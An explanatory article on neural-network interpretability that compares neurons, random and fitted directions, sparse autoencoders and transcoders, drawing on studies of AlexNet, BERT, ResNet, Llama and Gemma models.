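The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient for rare concepts. Suppose lamps cover 20,000 pixels of the dataset and a channel marks 10,000 pixels, of which 1,500 are on lamps. The IoU is 1,500/28,500 ≈ 0.053, so the channel counts as a lamp detector even though 85 per cent of the pixels it marks show something else. For very common concepts, the threshold can be impossible to reach. A channel marks only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so if a colour covers 20 per cent of them, even a channel that marks only pixels of that colour has an IoU of at most about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025.

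Bau and colleagues applied the method to the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They also multiplied the layer's activation vectors by a random rotation Q and scored the 256 new coordinates in the same way. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer concepts. With partial rotations, the number of concepts fell as the rotation grew. Rotations are reversible, so none of them removed any information.

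The lamp example shows how a rotation can have this effect. Suppose a new coordinate mixes the lamp channel equally with a dog channel, and half of its 10,000 marked pixels come from each channel. Only 750 of the marked pixels are now on lamps, and the IoU drops to about 0.026. A random rotation mixes all 256 channels, with a typical weight of 1/16 each. We would expect few of the new coordinates to match a concept if concepts lie along the channels. If concepts were equally common in all directions, the rotation would change which concepts had detectors but not how many.

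The score counts distinct concepts, so it also falls if many rotated coordinates match the same concept. It depends on the list of labels too, and the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) points out that all methods that rely on labelled examples have this limitation. People could interpret 194 of the fifth layer's 256 channels. They accepted Network Dissection's label for 71 per cent of these, and a description written by another person for 91 per cent. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, reports that nearly all the interpretable channels in the first layer respond to colours or textures, while most of those in the fifth respond to objects. The labels therefore suit the layer used in the rotation test better than they would suit an early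 layer.

### Why almost any direction can seem to have a theme

Szegedy and colleagues required only that the top few images share something a viewer could notice, whereas Bau and colleagues required a match with one labelled concept across the most active 0.5 per cent of positions in a large dataset. A direction can easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how often the first standard gives a positive result in a language model. They collected 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took BERT's final 768-coordinate vector for a special marker at the start. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained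 the top sentences for some direction or a random selection.

| Ten sentences from one source | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions were as easy to interpret as coordinates, much as in the 2013 study. But the patterns depended on where the sentences came from. For coordinate 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per coordinate across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because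 anyone who used only one source would have thought the coordinate had a single clear meaning.

They trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. Suppose one source has song questions clustered near (4, 1) and cooking questions near (1, 3). The first axis ranks the songs highest, and the second ranks the cooking questions highest. A direction between them, (0.8, 0.6), gives the songs 3.8 and the cooking questions 2.6. Whichever direction we choose, the top sentences come from one cluster and share a theme. If another source has battles near (3, −2) and sport near (0, −4), the first axis seems to represent battles there instead of songs.

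Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate's value rose. This was true of 27.0 per cent of word-coordinate pairs in the novels and 22.7 per cent in the question-answering dataset, but only 7.4 per cent in both. For about four fifths of those shared pairs, the word's frequency either rose in both sources or fell in both.

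The coordinates of BERT's final vector aren't neurons in the strict sense, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on them. We therefore have less reason to expect them to be clearer than random directions, and the result doesn't contradict the rotation test on AlexNet. The warning about top examples also applies to real neurons, which is a good reason to draw the examples from several kinds of text, as Choi and colleagues did with chat conversations and web pages.

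### Removing the activation function

Godfrey and colleagues suspected that the advantage of neurons over rotated axes depends on ReLU, because a ReLU layer allows only reordering and rescaling of its neurons. To test this, they repeated the dissection experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to its input and applies ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without that final ReLU. The third, a newer design called ConvNeXt, also has no activation function at that point.

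| Network | Activation function after the sum | Interpretable coordinates as the axes rotate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | About the same number |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

The two ResNets have nearly the same design and learned the same task, so comparing them gives good evidence that the nonlinearity is the cause. If the scoring method favoured the stored axes for some other reason, or if training lined up concepts with the axes regardless of the activation function, rotation should have reduced the number of interpretable coordinates in both. The experiment also measures the share of coordinates that match a concept, so the drop in the ordinary ResNet-50 can't come only from several coordinates matching the same concept.

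However, both networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable coordinates before rotation, so rotation could remove fewer of them. This could hide a small advantage of the stored axes in the modified ResNet-50, but it can't explain why rotation increased the number of interpretable coordinates in ConvNeXt and in a convolutional layer inside the modified ResNet's blocks. In those places, the stored axes were, if anything, less interpretable than random ones.

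The scoring method may also partly explain the low numbers. It uses only a coordinate's highest values, so in a network without the ReLU it misses whatever large negative values represent.

Robinson and Bonner's finding that coordinates can specialise without an activation function doesn't contradict these results, because a coordinate can help predict brain activity without matching any named concept.

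### Directions that are clearer than neurons

Random directions are a weak baseline because each one mixes all the neurons in the layer. Newer studies compare neurons with directions that an algorithm has fitted to the activations.

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues found that people could interpret the principal components of AlexNet's activations better than its neurons. They chose a series of points along each direction and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. They then showed 22 participants the resulting row of images both in the right order and shuffled, and asked them to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, and the differences were largest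 in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

This test may put neurons at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to their meaning. If a is a patch's activation vector and b a direction of length 1, the squared distance from a to the point tb is

‖a − tb‖² = ‖a‖² − 2t(a·b) + t²

The term t² is the same for every patch, so the closest patches have a small ‖a‖² or a large t(a·b). If a·b varies little between patches, ‖a‖² largely decides the ranking, and mostly the same patches are closest at every point. Participants then see no change they could recognise, even if the neuron responds to something simple. Principal components with high variance rarely have this problem.

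Dey and colleagues also report that 42 principal components account for 80 per cent of the variance in the first fully connected layer, while 2,782 neurons are needed to account for the same share. This shows how widely the layer spreads its variance over the neurons. But the comparison favours principal components by construction, because no other 42 perpendicular directions can account for more variance than the first 42 components. An ablation experiment was a fairer test of whether these directions matter to the network. In most layers, removing the principal components with the highest variance reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance.

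Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three experiments with ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG16. They compared neurons with directions from dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Their version, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a table of activations A as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

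where each row of A is one activation vector, each column of D is a direction, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each vector. No entry of Z or D may be negative, which suits activations that have passed through a ReLU.

For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most strongly and factorised the whole layer's activations for those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Suppose fur activates three neurons as (2, 1, 0) and wheels activate them as (2, 0, 1). The first neuron responds equally to both, so its top images are a mixture of animals and cars. The factorisation can separate the two patterns, and the top images for the direction (2, 1, 0) then show mostly fur.

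In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, nine contrasting images, and two more images. The participant had to decide which of the two belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
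| II, with matched subjects | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched subjects | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers added the matched subjects because participants in Experiment I could sometimes solve a trial by elimination. If the contrasting images all showed monkeys, the image without a monkey was probably the right answer, even if the participant didn't know what the first nine images had in common. In the later experiments, the contrasting images showed the same kinds of subject as the first nine where possible. The gap between neurons and dictionary directions in ResNet-50 then grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points.

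Guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is. If participants recognised the pattern in a share s of trials and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be s + (1 − s)/2. By this estimate, they recognised the pattern in about 52 per cent of the neuron trials in Experiment II and 70 per cent of the dictionary trials. Many neurons are reasonably clear, though less so than the dictionary directions. Participants also did better with dictionary directions from deeper layers, but the trend with depth wasn't statistically significant for neurons.

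Colin and colleagues measured how close the dictionary directions were to single neurons. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and ‖d‖₂ is the length. A neuron direction scores 1, and a direction with equal weights on all neurons scores 0. The average was 0.45 in VGG16 and 0.40 in ResNet-50. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction with equal weights on 100 neurons and none on the others would score 0.40, while a random direction with its minus signs removed would score about 0.22. The dictionary directions thus combine many neurons but are still closer to the stored axes than random directions are.

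The choice of basis also affected how the two networks compared. Their neurons were about equally interpretable, but ResNet-50's dictionary directions were more interpretable by a small but significant margin. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 uses more superposition, which would make its individual neurons less clear. Its lower alignment score is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

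The design gives dictionary directions an advantage, because each represents only the most common pattern among a neuron's top images, while the neuron responds strongly to all of those images. Participants might also have done better with neurons if they had seen only the images that share that pattern. The researchers didn't factorise the activations for a full range of images, so the study doesn't show whether a complete dictionary for a layer would be as clear. They also didn't test random directions, so we can't compare neurons, random directions and dictionary directions on one scale.

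### What each measure counts and misses

| Measure | A direction does well if | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at top examples | People notice something that the examples share | Different meanings in other datasets |
| Network Dissection | The most active image regions overlap with one labelled concept | Patterns without a label, and very common concepts |
| Putting image patches in order | People can see a steady change along the direction | Clear directions with little variance |
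| Matching images | People can tell which new image activates the direction | Whether people could say what the pattern is |

Three of the four measures use only or mainly the strongest activations. But *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that networks also use lower ranges of activation in their decisions. The ordering test covers the whole range, but uses only the patches closest to each point.

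These measures don't show how a direction affects the network's output, which requires different tests, as Oikarinen notes in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). Colin and colleagues tested this separately by estimating how sensitive the network's score for a class was to each neuron and to the matching dictionary direction. The dictionary directions, which people found clearer, had slightly more influence than the neurons in VGG16, and there was no significant difference in ResNet-50.

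## Should a language model be analysed by neurons or by learned features?

Many researchers who study language models also came to prefer learned directions to neurons. They began moving to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023 and later to transcoders. But in several newer tests on language models, neurons do about as well as learned features if the analyst reads their activations before the down projection and keeps only the strongest.

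### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation vector a into a longer list of feature activations f, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds a from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Row k of W_enc is feature k's encoder direction, and column k of W_dec is its decoder direction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_k

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest feature activations, a method called TopK.

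The earlier layer in which two neurons shared three features, A, B and C, shows what this can achieve. An SAE can separate the features with the same formulas that the next layer used there:

f_A = ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1), f_B = ReLU(a_1 − a_2), f_C = ReLU(a_2 − a_1)

The decoder directions are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). (SAEs usually keep these at length 1, which would only make the numbers less tidy.)

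| Features present | Activations | SAE features A, B and C | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | (1, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | (0, 1) |
| A and B | (2, 0) | 1, 2, 0 | (3, 1) |

The SAE makes no error when one feature is present, but it does when two are. A real SAE has to learn such directions from unlabelled activations. It relies on sparsity, because describing A takes two nonzero numbers with the two neurons but only one with the SAE.

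Two papers in 2023 persuaded much of the field to analyse learned features instead of neurons. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a clear meaning. Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's automatic method for scoring interpretability and found that sparse autoencoder features had higher average scores than other directions, including those of the standard basis.

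### From describing activations to imitating a block

An SAE describes the activations at one place but not how the network computed them. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the input x of an MLP block and has to predict the block's output:

MLP output ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Analysts can then replace the block with the transcoder and trace how a feature in one layer affects features in later layers. Anthropic researchers also use cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers as well as their own.

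A simple MLP block has almost the same formula as a transcoder. Its neurons' read directions correspond to the rows of W_enc, and their write directions to the columns of W_dec. The transcoder adds sparsity and is usually wider. Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, has 10,240 neurons in each MLP block, and public transcoders for it have about 262,000 features per layer. An analyst can therefore treat the neurons as a narrow transcoder that comes with the model, and run the same tests on both.

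### What learned features cost

Learned features require an extra training run and describe the network's activations only approximately. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that a public sparse autoencoder for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in the MLP block's output. The other 41 per cent is in an error vector that no feature describes.

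Features can also split. A wider SAE may replace one feature for a topic with several narrower ones, so the list of features depends on the width the researchers chose.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake", and their decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The word "snake" should activate both at strength 1, which adds 2λ to the training loss. But if the decoder direction for "snake" tilts to include the first-letter direction, that feature alone can reconstruct the same vector at strength 1.41, which adds only 1.41λ. The first-letter feature is then inactive on "snake", and an analyst who trusts its label would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the word's first letter.

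Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn mostly different features. SAEs can also find seemingly meaningful features in a transformer that has never been trained. Ye and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that every learned feature belongs to the model.

### Scoring neurons as if they were SAE features

Ye and colleagues tested neurons with SAEBench, a set of benchmarks that other researchers had designed for SAEs. In one version they used all the neurons in a layer, and in another only the ten with the largest activations on each token. They also scored MLP layers with random weights. The table shows some results for the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

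| Measure | SAE | All neurons | Ten largest neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.594 | 1 | 0.238 | 1 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Sparse probing | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise a property of the text from a few features. Automatic interpretation works like OpenAI's scoring of neuron descriptions, except that the language model predicts only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. The last measure is how well the features separate two properties that tend to occur together in the data, such as gender and profession.

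Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a limited advantage. The results for random weights suggest a more cautious reading, because some of these measures hardly distinguish a trained layer from an untrained one. For example, the neurons have an excellent absorption score, but random weights score almost as well. On automatic interpretation, which separates the columns better, the neurons achieve about 60 per cent of the SAE's advantage over random weights, and the ten largest neurons achieve about 94 per cent. However, those ten neurons explain less than a quarter of the variance, so they are easier to interpret but leave out most of the layer's output. On the last measure the SAE scores much higher, but its margin of error is ±0.323, and Ye and colleagues call the measure highly unstable.

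One author also judged 50 features of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing where each came from. The annotator found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons in the top-ten version, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Neurons and SAE features were about equally clear, and most of both were uninterpretable. The transcoder's lead is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, although it depends on one person's judgement. Most of that lead came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Features for broader concepts numbered 8, 9, 9 and 11, in the same order.

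The two methods can score similarly and still find different things. When Ye and colleagues compared each transcoder feature's decoder direction with the neurons' write directions, only 3 per cent of the features had a cosine above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66 per cent had none above 0.3. The unmatched features might be simpler parts of what the neurons represent, or they might be artefacts of the transcoder. Ye and colleagues couldn't determine which from their experiment.

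### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Benchmarks like these score features one at a time. Arora and colleagues instead asked how many units a model needs for a task. They used incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama 3.1 8B should score "have" higher than "has". They measured performance, m, as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one.

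A circuit is a small set of units that should be responsible for the behaviour. To test one, Arora and colleagues kept its units and replaced all other units of the same kind with their average activations. If m(circuit) is the result, m(model) the ordinary score, and m(none) the score with every unit replaced, then

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(model) − m(none)]

Completeness uses the same formula, but replaces the circuit's units and keeps the others. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the ordinary model scores 5 and the fully averaged model scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 1.2, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Completeness matters because a model may have backup units, and a circuit that leaves them out can still be faithful.

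There are too many units to test separately, so the researchers estimated each unit's importance and selected the highest-ranking ones. The basic estimate is the difference in a unit's activation between two versions of the sentence, such as one with "secretaries" and one with "secretary", multiplied by the gradient of m with respect to that activation. Because the gradient can change between the two versions, a method called integrated gradients averages it over several steps from one to the other.

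With this method, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the outputs as their "neurons", even though the outputs have no special axes. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs therefore came from a weak baseline. But circuits made of MLP activations were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

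Arora and colleagues closed this gap with RelP, another way of estimating importance. RelP treats three nonlinear parts of the computation as constants for a given input: the number that RMSNorm divides by, the attention weights, and the factor between 0 and 1 in SiLU. A gated neuron then becomes a product, a = s·g·u, with s fixed. If s is 0.88, g is 2 and u is 3, the activation is 5.28. Multiplying g by its gradient gives 5.28, and so does multiplying u by its gradient, so together they count the activation twice. RelP therefore halves both. It needs one backward pass, whereas the researchers used ten for integrated gradients.

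With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to the SAE features. The final tests used the original model, so RelP's simplifications could affect which neurons it selected but not how well those neurons performed. The comparison also favoured SAEs in one respect, because a circuit of SAE features could include the SAE's whole error vector as a single unit. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

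Some of the neurons were obviously connected with grammar. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, L19/N12056, activates negatively on plural English subjects such as "they", and its positive activations seem to correspond to plural forms of the verb "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. Its automatic description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") for the positive side but only "direct references to objects or concepts" for the negative side, so it misses the property that mattered for the task. The sentences come from four simple templates, and a task that depends on one grammatical property may need fewer neurons than most.

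### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Naming the capital of the state that contains a given city is a harder task because the model has to combine two facts. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in another model with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

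RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers then chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the categories in the Anthropic study.

| Group | Neurons | Example from the automatic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various Texas locations |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
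| Say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, labelled "state", didn't change the top answer.

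This is good evidence that small groups of neurons carry identifiable steps of the reasoning, but weaker evidence that a person can read the whole circuit. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and they already knew which steps to look for. The other 234 neurons also contributed to the answer. Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation, because a person can't easily interpret that many.

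The "say a capital" group includes L23/N8079, the neuron that could change most of the model's answers by itself. Rescaling it switched the top answer in those cases from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" for the Dallas question. The neuron therefore seems to contribute to the second step, from the state to its capital, and not to the first.

### Transcoder features that match a neuron

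If neurons and learned features give similar circuits, one reason could be that they are partly the same directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

A gated neuron has two read directions, w_gate and w_up, but a transcoder feature has only one encoder direction. To compare them, the researchers used the fact that SiLU and similar functions leave large positive numbers almost unchanged. A strongly active neuron is then approximately a = g·u, and the direction of the input change that affects it most is

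u·w_gate + g·w_up

This is 3(w_up + w_gate) if g and u are both 3, and 3(w_up − w_gate) if g is 3 and u is −3. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, each with a single encoder direction.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so such a match is very unlikely to be chance. In most of the transcoders, the matching features form a separate cluster.

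Neuron features are a small share of the features in most transcoders but a large share of those active at any moment. The table uses a threshold of 0.7 and shows averages for the first and second halves of each model's layers.

| Model | Neuron features in late layers, as a share of all features | Share of active features, early layers | Share of active features, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
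| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

The headline claim that over half of the activations in late layers come from neuron features is true by this measure for seven of the 13 transcoders. The share ranges from 14 to 59 per cent. It usually rises with depth, but it falls in two of the models.

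These numbers help explain Ye and colleagues' result. They found few matches because they counted every feature equally and used a stricter threshold. Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as the others on average, so they have much more weight in a count of activations. Neuron features aren't exact copies of their neurons, though. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron, even when only the neuron's stronger activations are counted.

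### Do the other features come back after retraining?

The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. All the transcoders used TopK and approximated the same layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
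| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider roughly doubled the number of features that recur. Even the widest transcoder had only about 22,000 recurring features, close to the 20,480 units you get by counting the positive and negative signs of each neuron in the layer separately. Many of the other features had hardly moved from their random starting directions, which explains why training from a new random start gives different ones.

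But this pattern did not hold for JumpReLU transcoders, which set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. One with about 262,000 features had roughly 67,000 that recurred and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of its recurring features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't explain these features. Their abstract claims that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP block. That claim is too strong for JumpReLU transcoders, which make up most of the 13 public ones.

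They also measured how small changes in a block's input affect its output. The Jacobian is the table of these effects for every pair of input and output coordinates. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the block's. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. An equal number of real neurons did better than the whole transcoder. We should expect some of this, since each neuron's effect is by definition part of the block's Jacobian. The measurement also covers only small changes, so it can't show what removing a feature would do.

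Removing features gave less clear results. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting these to zero reduced accuracy from about 94 to 24 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing only the 63 that closely match a neuron reduced accuracy to 75.2 per cent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6 per cent. The two groups may be able to compensate for each other, in which case the 24 features do matter.

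### Where each kind of unit does better

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran several direct comparisons between transcoder features and neurons, usually keeping only the most active neurons on each token.

| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Replacement: does the model make the same predictions with the simplified blocks? | Neurons, after extra training |
| Reconstruction: how close is the output of each simplified block to the original? | Transcoders |
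| Sparse probing: can one unit recognise a property of the text? | Neurons, by a small margin |
| Two-word phrases: is there a unit for each phrase? | Transcoders |
| Do a unit's strongest examples have a common theme? | About equal |
| Do examples from its whole range have a common theme? | Transcoders |

Neurons do better at replacement but worse at reconstruction, which is possible because reconstruction error includes differences that don't affect later layers. Suppose a block should output (4, 3), but later layers use only the first coordinate. An output of (4, 0) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the predictions unchanged, while (3, 3) has an error of 1 and changes them. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

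In the replacement test, however, simply dropping the weaker neurons worked badly, and neurons overtook the transcoders only after the researchers added a trained matrix to the output of each block. They trained these matrices partly to match the original model's predictions, which is what the test measures, and they mention no similar fine-tuning for the transcoders. In another test, which measured how completely a traced circuit accounted for the model's output, some of the Gemma transcoders did better than neurons at practical circuit sizes.

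The sparse probing test used 113 yes-or-no tasks on topics such as sentiment, programming languages and facts. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example activates the unit more than a randomly chosen negative one. In all eight models, neurons scored 0.01 to 0.07 higher than transcoder features. These scores show that some neuron separates the two classes, but not that it represents the property being tested.

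The test with two-word phrases, such as "social security", shows how large that difference can be. Across 1,500 phrases, the best neurons in Gemma 3 4B had a nearly perfect average score of 0.988. But the text that activated each selected unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and for practically none of the neurons. A language has far more common phrases than a layer has neurons, so we would expect learned features to help most here. The training method also matters. In Qwen 3 4B, the text contained the phrase for 21.7 per cent of the features from one kind of transcoder, but for only 2.6 per cent of those from a plain TopK transcoder.

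For the last two tests, a language model saw ten excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did as well as transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the top of the activation range. When the excerpts came from the whole range, the results fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features. The toy networks with shared neurons had the same pattern.

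A case from Gemma 3 4B shows how a transcoder can clear up such a mixture. Asked to translate the Russian word for "red", the model activates three neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has a feature whose strongest examples all contain "red", and its decoder direction is approximately

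0.68·(first neuron) + 0.38·(second neuron) + smaller parts of two others

The cosine between this combination and the feature's real direction is 0.85. Here the learned feature is a better unit than any of the neurons because it corresponds to what they have in common. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this result as preliminary evidence because it is a single example.

Other published comparisons favour learned features. Paulo and colleagues found that a language model could explain learned features better than it could explain neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that their own results partly explain this difference but don't eliminate it. They used automatic judges for all their large-scale tests of clarity, and they studied mainly strong activations in base models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants. It makes sense to start with the most active neurons in the late layers of base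 models, where neuron features are common, and to use a transcoder when those neurons have mixed meanings. The evidence favours starting with learned features for early layers or very specific concepts.

The case for analysing neurons could be even stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which have many separate MLP blocks in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, half as many as the features in a typical transcoder. The two numbers are about equal if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on such models, but they trained transcoders for only one layer of one model. Transcoders trained from ordinary starting weights matched a quarter of the layer's neurons, and those trained from the neurons' own directions matched 44 per cent.

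### Training a model to have readable neurons

Researchers can also change the model instead of the method of analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed the parts of each model that a simple task didn't need. The remaining circuits often contained individual neurons and residual-stream coordinates that corresponded to natural concepts, with few connections between them.

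Requiring most weights to be zero gives the residual stream special axes that it lacks in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would still leave the network's outputs unchanged, but it would mix the rows or columns of each weight matrix and fill in nearly all the zeros. The requirement therefore favours the stored axes over almost any others, and it does so during training, before the directions of the model's features are fixed.

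At a fixed size, models with fewer nonzero weights have simpler circuits but predict text less well. Making the models larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is less than a hundredth of the number in Llama 3.1 8B.
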